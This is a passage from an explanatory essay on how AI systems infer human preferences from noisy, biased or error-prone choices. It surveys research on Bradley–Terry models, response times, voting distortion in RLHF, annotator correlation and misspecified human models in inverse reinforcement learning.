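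The results depend heavily on the assumption that the simulated AI knew every teacher's β. Choices depend only on β times the gap, so if β were unknown but constant, the AI could still learn that one gap is ten times another, which is enough for the travel decision. But it couldn't learn how large either gap is on a fixed scale. Even a perfect teacher could reveal relative weights, such as how much spiciness makes up for a dirty kitchen, if the AI asked about enough different restaurants. So part of the information that less rational teachers add is about scale, and the AI can use it only because it knows β.

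*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) calls the assumption of a known β unrealistic and proposes a method that estimates β from the teachers' answers. The method also accounts for the cost of each question and plans several steps ahead, so the AI can decide to stop asking and act. Freedman and colleagues note that several well-known RLHF projects treated all their feedback as coming from one teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

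### What uncertain decisions reveal

A perfect chooser can reveal how strong her preferences are if the AI asks her about gambles. In the travel example, the AI could offer her the train or a flight that might be cancelled. If flying is better by 1, she takes the flight whenever it is more than 50% likely to run. If flying is better by only 0.1, the flight must be more than 91% likely to run before she takes it. The AI can find her threshold to within one percentage point in seven questions by halving the range of possible thresholds each time. A noisy chooser is less informative than this at any level of noise, so the perfect chooser is again the best case if the AI can ask the right questions.

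The AI may not need to ask if it can watch someone make decisions under uncertainty. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses this problem, known as inverse decision theory. In one example, an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose she treats whenever the chance of a heart attack is at least 20%. At exactly 20%, she is indifferent, and treatment is four times as likely to be unnecessary as necessary. She must therefore consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, she would treat exactly the patients who needed it, however bad she considered each mistake.

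Laidlaw and Russell proved how many decisions the AI has to see to find the doctor's threshold. If the patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 74 decisions are enough to find it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, the AI needs about 740. No method can do much better than this in general, and none can find the threshold if there is no uncertainty.

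The doctor in this example is rational, though uncertain. Laidlaw and Russell also considered doctors who use their information badly, for instance by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose such a doctor treats a patient whose chance of a heart attack is 30% based on those two measures but only 5% once an ECG is included. An AI that assumes she used the ECG will infer that she considers a missed heart attack at least 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If it correctly assumes she ignored the ECG, it can infer only that she considers it at least 2.3 times as bad.

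If the AI knows which information the doctor ignores, the number of decisions it needs to find her threshold follows the same formula as for a rational doctor. If it must also work out what she ignores, it can still find her threshold under some further conditions, but it needs more decisions. Halving the error then takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

These results hold even if a doctor ignores some evidence, but only if she judges the rest correctly. Suppose she treats patients only when their real chance of a heart attack is at least 40%, because she believes that chance is 20%. The AI will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it four times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the AI knows the real chances and that people minimize their expected loss, which they acknowledge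 may not be true.

### Mistakes that save effort

The noisily rational person may also be more rational than she looks. The economist Christopher Sims proposed that acquiring information takes attention, in proportion to how much the information reduces a person's uncertainty. Under this theory, called rational inattention, a person will leave some differences unexamined because finding them isn't worth the effort.

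Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such a person chooses. With two options, their result becomes

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B) + h)/λ))

Here λ is the utility she gives up for each unit of information, and h raises the chance that she picks A if A looked better before she examined either option. If the options looked alike beforehand, h is 0 and this is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1/λ. A person with β = 2 could therefore be fully rational and give up 0.5 units of utility for each unit of information. On this view, a perfect chooser is just as rational as she is but gives up no utility to get information.

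The head start can mislead an AI. Suppose λ is 0.5 and h is 0.5 because A comes from a source she trusts. If the two options are equally good, she still picks A 73% of the time, and an AI that uses the ordinary formula will conclude that A is better by 0.5. When information is harder to get, her choices depend more on how the options looked beforehand and less on what they are worth.

### Do people pay more attention when more is at stake?

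If λ stays the same, rational inattention predicts people will make fewer mistakes when they know more is at stake. For someone with λ = 0.5, multiplying a gap of 0.1 by ten would raise the share of correct choices from 55% to 88%. According to *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025), economists disagree about whether attention responds to incentives at all. Sims's 2003 model gives people a fixed amount of attention, while Matějka and McKay let them use more at a cost. If the amount is fixed, raising the stakes would change only what people attend to.

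In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether very large stakes improved the performance of 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students answered questions that people commonly get wrong, such as how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Some could win about $1.30 and others $130, more than a typical student's monthly income. The larger prize increased response times by about 40%, but performance improved significantly on only one of six tasks, a test of whether people can resist an intuitive wrong answer. Even with the larger prize, error rates were between 40% and 90%. A group of 68 researchers had predicted a much larger improvement.

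The students evidently tried harder, which suggests that effort isn't fixed. But more effort doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to solve the problem. It may help more with simpler tasks, such as checking whether a summary leaves something out.

Errors may also depend on how easy a difference is to see, not just on how much it matters. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes a perceptual experiment by Dean and Neligh in which people found it easier to tell stimuli apart when the stimuli were less similar, even when the payoffs were the same. This contradicts the standard measure of the effort of paying attention, which ignores how similar the stimuli are.

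For AI training, this may be the most serious problem with inferring the strength of a preference from mistakes. It arises whenever a large difference is hidden, as in Xing's example of the misleading answer. If annotators miss a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose, their votes may split evenly even though the error could be fatal. Mistakes reveal how much is at stake only if differences that matter more are also easier to see, or if people look harder for them and find them.

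### How long people take to choose

People also reveal how strong their preferences are by how quickly they choose. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both choices and response times, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option by a threshold amount, *a*. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. A more cautious person has a higher threshold, so she takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

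*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) explains that the model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry formula, with β = 2a. The model also gives a simple way to find the gap. If each choice of A counts as 1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals the gap divided by a.

The table shows the model's results for a person with a = 1, and so β = 2. The last two columns show roughly how many choices an AI would need to measure the gap with a typical error of 10%, if it knows a.

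| Gap | Picks the better option | Average time | Choices needed without times | Choices needed with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 10,100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 1,100 | 34 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 | 113,000 | 17 |

Response times add almost nothing when the gap is small, because the person's mistakes already provide most of the information. They help enormously when the gap is large and she hardly ever makes a mistake. A cautious person's hesitation can therefore reveal how strong her preferences are even when her choices reveal little. The disadvantage of learning from very reliable people comes partly from recording only their choices.

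Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved a more general version of this result for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. The error in the estimated weights grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when response times are ignored, but much more slowly when they are used. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* tested a similar method in simulations based on three sets of real choices, and found that response times helped the AI identify the best option. The simulated people, however, behaved exactly as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

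### Tests on real people

Real people's response times have given mixed results. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a group's average preferences without knowing who had made each choice. They used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match, and adding response times raised this to 0.998. The improvement was small because choices alone already worked well here. Their theory also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, so a slow, careful person could look like someone with weak preferences.

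Choices between chatbot answers are harder to time, because longer texts take longer to read. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. They treated quicker choices as stronger preferences, and ranked response times separately for each worker so that naturally slow people wouldn't distort the ranking. Response times turned out to be a poor guide to preference strength, possibly because having to rate and justify their choices hid how long workers took to make them.

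Agreement between workers was much more useful. Four workers judged each pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues treated preferences as stronger when more of them agreed. This raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the standard method. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. The gain from using agreement fits the idea that people make fewer mistakes when the gap between two options is large, although people may also disagree because they want different things.

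A more direct test is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers to their own questions, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The formula predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. Some of the people who didn't repeat a strong preference may also have been careless or changed their minds, and neither would reveal how much better the answer was.

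People's inconsistencies can also lean in particular directions, as Ghafouri and colleagues found among annotators in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas random errors would have largely cancelled out. An AI that treats such inconsistencies as random will misjudge how strong a preference is.

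## Combining the choices of many error-prone people

AI companies usually collect comparisons from many annotators or users, sometimes only one from each, and train a single model on all of them. Random mistakes can reveal how strongly a person prefers something, and they can do the same for a group even if each member chooses only once.

Suppose a developer has to pick one of two answer styles, A and B, for all users. Sixty percent of users prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 0.9. B is better on average, by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, but the developer sees only which style each user picks. The last column of the table shows roughly how many users must vote before the majority has a 95% chance of picking B.

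| How people choose | Comparisons that A wins | Majority picks | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without error | 60% | A | – |
| Noisily, β = 50 | 59.6% | A | – |
| Noisily, β = 5 | 37.8% | B | 43 |
| Noisily, β = 1 | 43.1% | B | 140 |
| Noisily, β = 0.1 | 49.3% | B | 12,000 |
| 20% lapses, otherwise without error | 58% | A | – |

If nobody makes mistakes, A wins, because a weak preference counts for as much as a strong one. With β = 5, the people who prefer A pick it only 62% of the time, so their votes largely cancel out, while the people who prefer B pick it 99% of the time, so B wins. When β is above about 16, A's supporters make so few mistakes that A wins again.

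Lapses are equally common in both groups, so they move the result towards an even split but can't reverse it. Even if 90% of the choices were lapses, A would still win 51% of comparisons.

### Measuring the loss

Researchers who study voting measure this kind of loss as distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the option the method picks, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always picks an option with the highest average benefit. If users get nothing from the style they like less, A is worth 0.06 on average and B is worth 0.36, so a method that picks A here has a distortion of at least 6.

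The classical results assume that people rank every option without error. They usually also assume that each person has one unit of utility to divide among the options, since otherwise any rule that always names a single winner could do infinitely badly. Even with this limit on utility, distortion grows with the number of options, m. Alipour and Goyal (2026) explain in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that it grows at least in proportion to m² for any rule that always names a single winner, and at least in proportion to √m for rules that may pick at random.

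This can happen under plurality voting, which elects the option with the most first choices. With ten options, the winner may have barely more than 10% of the votes, all from people who like the ten options almost equally and value each at about 0.1. If everyone else values the winner at about 0, it is worth only 0.01 on average. Another option could be a very close second for most other people, who value it at 0.5, so that it is worth about 0.5 on average, or about 50 times as much as the winner.

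Two other rules do even worse in theory. The Borda rule ranks options by how often each wins against a randomly chosen alternative, and the Copeland rule ranks them by how many other options each beats in a majority vote. Suppose three groups of equal size each have a different favourite, worth one unit to them, and all rank the same fourth option second, although it is worth almost nothing to them. The fourth option beats each favourite by two to one, so both rules choose it. Each favourite is worth about a third of a unit on average and the fourth option can be worth arbitrarily little, so the distortion is unbounded.

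With β = 5, each favourite would instead beat the fourth option in about 66% of comparisons, because the group that cares about that favourite almost always picks it and the other two groups choose almost at random.

### A limit on the loss when people make mistakes

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much difference this makes in general. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone is noisily rational with the same β, and that each person makes one comparison. With unlimited comparisons, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, however many options there are, is

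(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The guarantee is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 10 at β = 20. It keeps growing as people make fewer mistakes, and has no limit for people who make none. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which someone would pick the worst option over the best one 1% of the time. The guarantee is then about 2.34.

The formula comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. For utilities between 0 and 1,

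chance of choosing A over B − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × u(A) − c × u(B)

where c is the amount by which the chance exceeds one half when A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Averaging over everybody, if A wins at least half the comparisons, then β/4 times A's average utility must be at least c times B's. B can therefore be at most β/(4c) times as good as A, which is the same formula written differently. In the example of the two styles, B is six times as good as A, so A can't win unless β is at least about 12.

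If the chance of choosing A rose in a straight line with the utility gap, the votes would measure the average gap exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that only a straight line allows this. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight when β is small. For people who never make mistakes, the curve becomes a step, and the votes show only how many people prefer each option.

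No method can beat the formula, because in some populations votes give no information about which option is best. Suppose β is 5 and about 2.5% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The special option is about 2.5 times as good as any other on average, but votes split evenly between any two options, so even infinitely many votes can't identify it.

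The loss in that example is only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alipour and Goyal point out that the framework assumes people compare options by the difference in their utilities but then measures the result by a ratio. The distortion can therefore be very high when the loss is small, if all the options are nearly worthless.

Assuming that people choose without error is therefore pessimistic if the aim is a high average benefit and the developer sees only one comparison from each person. Part of the problem is that the developer asks for a comparison. If the developer instead asked users how many minutes they would wait to get their preferred style, even perfectly rational users could reveal that B's supporters care more. Halpern and colleagues also describe results in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences.

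With real preferences, the error-free case may be much less bad than the theory allows. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as their true utilities and simulated comparisons from them. They measured the distortion for whichever of six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts or people with children, had the highest. A method that served everyone the same mix of coffees had an average distortion of 1.28 when the simulated people made no mistakes and 1.27 when β was 4. A method that could serve different groups different mixes reduced the error-free figure to 1.08, a far larger improvement than the mistakes brought.

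### Why standard RLHF can do much worse

Gölz and colleagues' formula describes the best method, but developers usually use a different one. Halpern and colleagues explain that an RLHF reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule does if it has unlimited data and can score each answer separately. If developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, the model ranks answers as the Copeland rule does. Alipour and Goyal proved that with noisy choices, both rules have a distortion of at most twice the lowest achievable, which puts the upper limit at about 5.1 when β = 5.

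But RLHF also limits how much training can change the probabilities of the model's answers. Gölz and colleagues proved that with this limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Suppose there are three possible answers, a, b and c, and β is 10. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, and both a and b lose to it nearly every time. But b loses slightly less often, because the few people who like it almost always pick it, so the reward model scores b above a. The starting model almost never produces c, and the limit on training keeps c rare, so the only real choice is between a and b. Training therefore moves the model towards b, although a is worth about 500 times as much on average.

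The example requires c to appear in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as a or b. Developers can avoid such a mismatch by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own answers. According to Brodkey and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) proved that the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to β if developers do this and also cap the rewards. The exponential result is therefore better evidence against careless data collection than against RLHF in general.

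Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem in another way. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, instead of giving each answer a score. In the example, it would compare a with b directly, and a wins 73% of those comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion whatever the starting model, the limit on training or the way developers choose pairs to compare. This is because the mix it finds cannot lose a vote to the permitted mix with the highest average benefit, so the inequality above limits how much better that other mix can be.

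The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes between two anonymous chatbots' answers. Gölz and colleagues calculate that when β is large, the top-ranked chatbot could be about β times less useful to the average user than another on the list. They add that the site shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, which could make the ranking less reliable.

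### Rules that mistakes make worse

Mistakes help only if the method combines enough choices for the errors to cancel. The simplest method that doesn't is random dictator, which picks one person at random and adopts whatever she chooses. Suppose everybody values one option at 1 and 999 others at 0. A person who never makes mistakes would always choose the best option, but a person with β = 5 would choose it only 13% of the time, because the small chances of picking each of the others add up. Borda and Copeland would still find the best option given enough people's votes.

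Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, found a similar reversal in a model where each person wants an option as close as possible to her own position. Without errors, random dictator looks better than Copeland because its distortion is 3 rather than 5. When people choose noisily, in one version of the model, Copeland's distortion is at most 2, while random dictator's grows at least as fast as √m. An analyst who assumed error-free voters would therefore recommend the worse of these two rules. They also warn that too much randomness can destroy useful information.

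According to Alipour and Goyal, plurality voting still performs poorly when people make mistakes. When many options are equally good, the people who like them can split their votes among them, and an option with only a few supporters can win because they all vote for it.

### What the helpful noise has to be like

The first requirement is a lot of data. At β = 0.1, the best achievable distortion is less than 1.001, which is almost perfect, but the developer in the first example would need about 12,000 choices to decide between just two styles. If β were ten times smaller, the developer would need about 100 times as many.

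The mistakes also have to become rarer as the utility gap grows, and at the same rate for everybody. Suppose A's supporters still have a β of 5, but B's supporters are reading in a second language and have a β of 0.1. A now wins 56% of comparisons, because B's supporters choose almost at random despite their strong preference. Noise also doesn't help if most people miss the difference that matters.

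A developer can't easily check whether everybody has the same β, because someone who chooses carefully looks the same as someone who cares a lot. If the developer assumes a single β, a careful person's preferences count for more than a careless person's. Placing everybody's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1 is also a decision about how much each person's preferences count, and developers can't tell whether it is the right one, however many comparisons they collect.

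Not everyone agrees that a high average benefit is the right goal. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would want A to win in the first example, since 60% of users prefer it. By that standard, the noisy vote produces the wrong result, and people who choose without error are the best case.

### When there is one right answer

Unlike the users in the first example, annotators who check whether a summary is accurate all want the same thing, and disagree only because some of them are mistaken. Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, is about such groups. If each person is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, it falls towards zero. The theorem assumes that people vote according to their own evidence, which strategic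 jurors may not do.

Here one idealized human who could see the correct answer would be enough, so that would be the best case. Noise can't add useful information about how strongly people prefer an answer, since everybody prefers the correct one. But independent mistakes do little harm if the developer can afford enough annotators.

Combining people's choices doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Suppose annotators are right 60% of the time in both columns of the table. In the first column, their errors are independent. In the second, a shared misconception makes all of them wrong on 30% of the questions, and each is independently right 86% of the time on the rest.

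| Number of annotators | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |
| 1,001 | More than 99.9% | 70% |

With the shared misconception, the majority can never be right more than 70% of the time. Errors don't have to be identical to cause this kind of limit. If annotators rate answers on a scale and any two annotators' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n ratings is only as good as averaging

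n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred annotators are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of annotators is worth more than ten. A shared anchor, such as a suggested score that all of them see before rating, could produce such a correlation.

Agreement among annotators doesn't reveal the problem, because in the example they are unanimous on the questions where the misconception misleads them and agree less on the others. An AI that treats agreement as a sign of a strong preference, as in Kaufmann and colleagues' method, would be most confident on the questions that everyone gets wrong.

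A split vote is ambiguous too. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard reward learning treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. If they are, and 60% of a large group picks A, the jury theorem implies that A is better. But the same split could come from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, in which case B may be better on average.

Asking the same people again can help tell these cases apart. If everybody has the same preference and picks A 60% of the time, a person's two answers will differ 48% of the time. If there are two groups with opposite preferences who never make mistakes, the answers will never differ. But people with a shared misconception will also repeat their answers, so a developer can't use consistency to distinguish a firm preference from a mistake that everyone makes. Finding such a mistake requires evidence from outside the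 group, such as a check by people with different training.

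## Systematic biases and the AI's model of them

Adding annotators doesn't remove a mistake they all share, but an AI that knew about the mistake could correct for it. If someone always says a job will take two weeks when it takes three, the AI can correct her estimates by adding half. The harm a bias does to reward inference therefore depends on how much the biased behaviour still reveals about the person's goals, and on how well the AI understands the bias. *Human irrationality* varied these two factors separately.

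### Changing one part of a plan

An idealized human plans according to the Bellman equation:

value of a situation = the highest, over all actions, of the average of (reward now + γ × value of the next situation)

Here the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The experimenters changed one part of the equation at a time, which produced eight kinds of error.

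| Part of the equation | What the simulated person does instead |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Chooses better actions more often, but with random errors |
| Chance of each outcome | Misjudges her control over events, or expects good (or bad) outcomes too often |
| Reward | Feels losses and gains unequally, and large amounts less than proportionally |
| Adding up rewards | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
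| Weight on the future | Discounts too steeply, ignores everything beyond a few steps, or discounts the near future much more steeply than the far future |

They then created 20 random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations paid a reward, and each reward could take four values, so a person could have any of 64 goals. An AI that knew exactly how the person planned watched up to 30 of her actions and used Bayes' rule to estimate her goal. Its score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to her true goal. An AI that has seen nothing gives each goal a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16, while one certain of the right goal scores 0.

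Seven of the eight errors, at one or more strengths, helped the AI learn more than it did from a perfectly rational person. Only the distorted view of gains and losses never helped. After 30 actions, the most informative people were a strong optimist, someone who misjudged her control over events, and a noisily rational person with β = 10. Psychologists find that people usually overestimate their control, but the second person underestimated hers, because she thought the possible results of each action were almost equally likely.

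The experimenters compared each error at the strength that most helped inference. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. So a biased person can be more informative than a rational one, but the experiment doesn't show whether a typical person is.

### What the short-sighted drivers revealed

The effect also appeared in a driving simulation similar to the earlier example of the short-sighted driver. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars while staying close to her target speed, and the AI must infer which of four possible weights she puts on speed. The experimenters varied how many steps ahead she planned and gave the AI this number.

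| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The probabilities in the last column are geometric averages calculated from the log loss. Guessing among four goals gives 25%, so the driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about her goal, because she merged in much the same way whatever it was. The other two drivers left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. We would expect a loss of 0.69 if two of the four goals led to overtaking, and 0.82 if only one did.

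A second method, which estimated the weights directly, also came closest to the true weights with the most short-sighted driver. But the AI drove best when it learned from the driver who planned five steps ahead. On a scale where 0 is continuing straight ahead at a constant speed and 1 is ideal driving, it scored 0.98 with that driver, 0.94 with the most short-sighted driver and 0.86 with the least short-sighted. The test was easier than a real one because the search for the weights started from the correct answer.

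An AI that only had to repeat the same merge could copy the rational driver without knowing why she drove that way. The extra information becomes valuable when the AI faces a new situation, where her goal matters and it has no example to copy.

### Two proofs about extreme cases

*Human irrationality* also proves that an irrational person can reveal everything about her goal in cases where a rational person reveals nothing. In the first proof, one action is always best and the goal determines only how good it is, so a rational person always takes that action. The irrational person follows a different pattern of actions for each goal. With ten situations and two actions there are 1,024 patterns, enough to identify any one of 1,024 goals. No real bias works like this, so the proof shows only what is possible in principle.

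The second proof relies on the fact that a noisily rational person's mistakes reveal how strongly she prefers one option to another, while a perfect chooser's behaviour doesn't. In this proof, one option is worth 0 and the other is worth a positive whole number.

Both proofs assume that the AI knows the person's entire policy, including the exact probability of choices she rarely makes. With β = 1, she picks the worthless option about once in 22,000 choices if the other option is worth 10, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. A real AI would have to watch hundreds of thousands of choices to tell the two cases apart.

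### When the AI has the wrong model

The experimenters next gave the AI a misspecified human model that treated everybody as noisily rational with β = 10, whatever their actual bias. This harmed the AI's estimates far more than the biases had when the AI modeled them correctly, and could leave it with a worse estimate than if it had learned nothing.

For example, suppose the café next door is worth 1 to someone, and a café across town is worth either 0 or 3, with equal probability. She never considers cafés beyond her own street, so she goes next door in either case, and her visits are no evidence of the far café's value to her. But an AI that assumes she is noisily rational with β = 1 expects her to go next door 73% of the time if the far café is worth 0, and only 12% of the time if it is worth 3. After three visits next door, it assigns 99.6% probability to the far café being worth 0. Its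 average log loss is then about 2.7, compared with 0.7 for an AI that ignored her visits, and it rises with every further visit.

An AI that knew she was short-sighted would avoid this mistake even if it misjudged how far ahead she looked, as long as it didn't think she looked all the way across town. The simulations gave similar results. In many cases, an AI that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did an AI that thought a person discounted the future too steeply when she actually ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps. An approximate model is therefore often enough to avoid the worst errors, but learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model.

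### Why behaviour can't supply the model

An AI can't learn which bias someone has just by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that, without some assumption about how she plans, her behaviour fits many combinations of goals and biases.

The simplest combinations tend to be the least helpful. For example, she might have no preferences, or she might want exactly what she does at each moment. Either theory requires only a description of her behaviour and one short rule. The more plausible theory, that she would enjoy the far café but never thinks of it, has to describe her goals and her biases separately. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complicated, so an AI that prefers the simplest explanation will tend to reject it.

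The possible loss is large. Suppose an AI must choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1 under the person's goal, but can't tell that goal from its opposite. If it picks the wrong action, it loses 2 compared with the better choice. The safest policy is to toss a coin, which loses 1 on average whichever goal is right. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, if any goal is possible, no policy can guarantee to lose less than half of the largest possible loss.

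Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the extra assumptions that separate goals from mistakes. People seem to share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

### Learning the bias

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few of these assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two other assumptions, that the AI knows her goals in some of the tasks or that she is close to rational. A neural network learned how simulated people turned goals into routes across a grid, then inferred their goals from their routes.

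The 12 simulated people were a rational one, five with different biases, and a version of each of these six who also made random errors. Shah and colleagues measured what share of the maximum reward an AI would earn for each person by pursuing the goals it had inferred.

| How the AI models people | Average of all 12 | Overconfident person | Overconfident person with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
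| Learns the bias, knows some goals | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Learns the bias, assumes near-rationality | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Assumes perfect rationality, plans exactly | 71.9% | 97.5% | 8.7% |

Learning the person's bias worked better on average than assuming one. But the first four methods rely on a neural network that approximates planning. With a rational person, an exact calculation earned 98.1%, while the network that knew some of her goals earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias.

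In their results, the effect of assuming perfect rationality seems to depend on the person. Exact planning with this assumption earned at least 87.5% with every biased person who made no random errors. One likely reason is that these people still usually reached the best square on the grid, which was most of what the AI needed to know. The same method failed almost completely with some of the people who made random errors. In this task, ignoring random error could therefore do much more harm than ignoring bias.

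Shah and colleagues also removed the assumption that people are close to rational, by no longer training the network on a rational planner first. The average then fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, even though the AI still had 8,000 examples of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead us to expect this drop.

### How accurate the model has to be

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Developers will therefore have to use models that are at least slightly wrong.

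Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in an AI's model of human behaviour can make it badly wrong about a person's goal. Suppose the AI observes actions that vary continuously, such as how hard someone presses a pedal. For any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the AI's model predicts but has a very different goal from the one the AI infers. The proof constructs this person by making her favour the actions that the AI happened to see, within ranges so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. A real bias is unlikely to match the data so precisely.

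They also proved a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour responds smoothly to their goals. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the inferred goal is then at most

(2/c) × divergence

where the divergence measures how far her choice probabilities are from those in the AI's model, and c is larger if her behaviour distinguishes more sharply between goals. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error.

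To test this on real behaviour, Hong and colleagues asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft. Many didn't allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers built a model from everyone's flights combined. They first had the AI assume a near-perfect pilot, then gradually changed that assumption to match the model. As they did, the AI's estimate of where people were trying to land improved. But a developer who doesn't already have an accurate model can't know whether each revision makes the AI's assumptions more accurate.

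The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose a person has four possible actions and rewards of at most 1, and her γ is 0.98 but the AI assumes 0.99. Hong and colleagues' formula for this kind of error allows a divergence of up to 400. For comparison, the divergence between someone who always picks the same one of two options and a model that gives each option a 50% chance is about 0.7.

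### Errors that an AI can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in an AI's model of people still let it rank every possible plan correctly, given unlimited data. If the AI assumes that people are noisily rational, it can have the wrong β, because that only rescales the rewards, but it can't be wrong about anything else. If it only needs to identify the best plans, assuming noisy rationality also works for anyone who takes the best actions more often than the others in every situation. If it assumes perfect rationality, it can't be wrong about anything by either standard.

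None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of plans, although they had earlier presumed that it would. They measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all plans identically. However small the error in the discount factor, the difference between the true and inferred reward functions can reach about 0.5, which they describe as very large.

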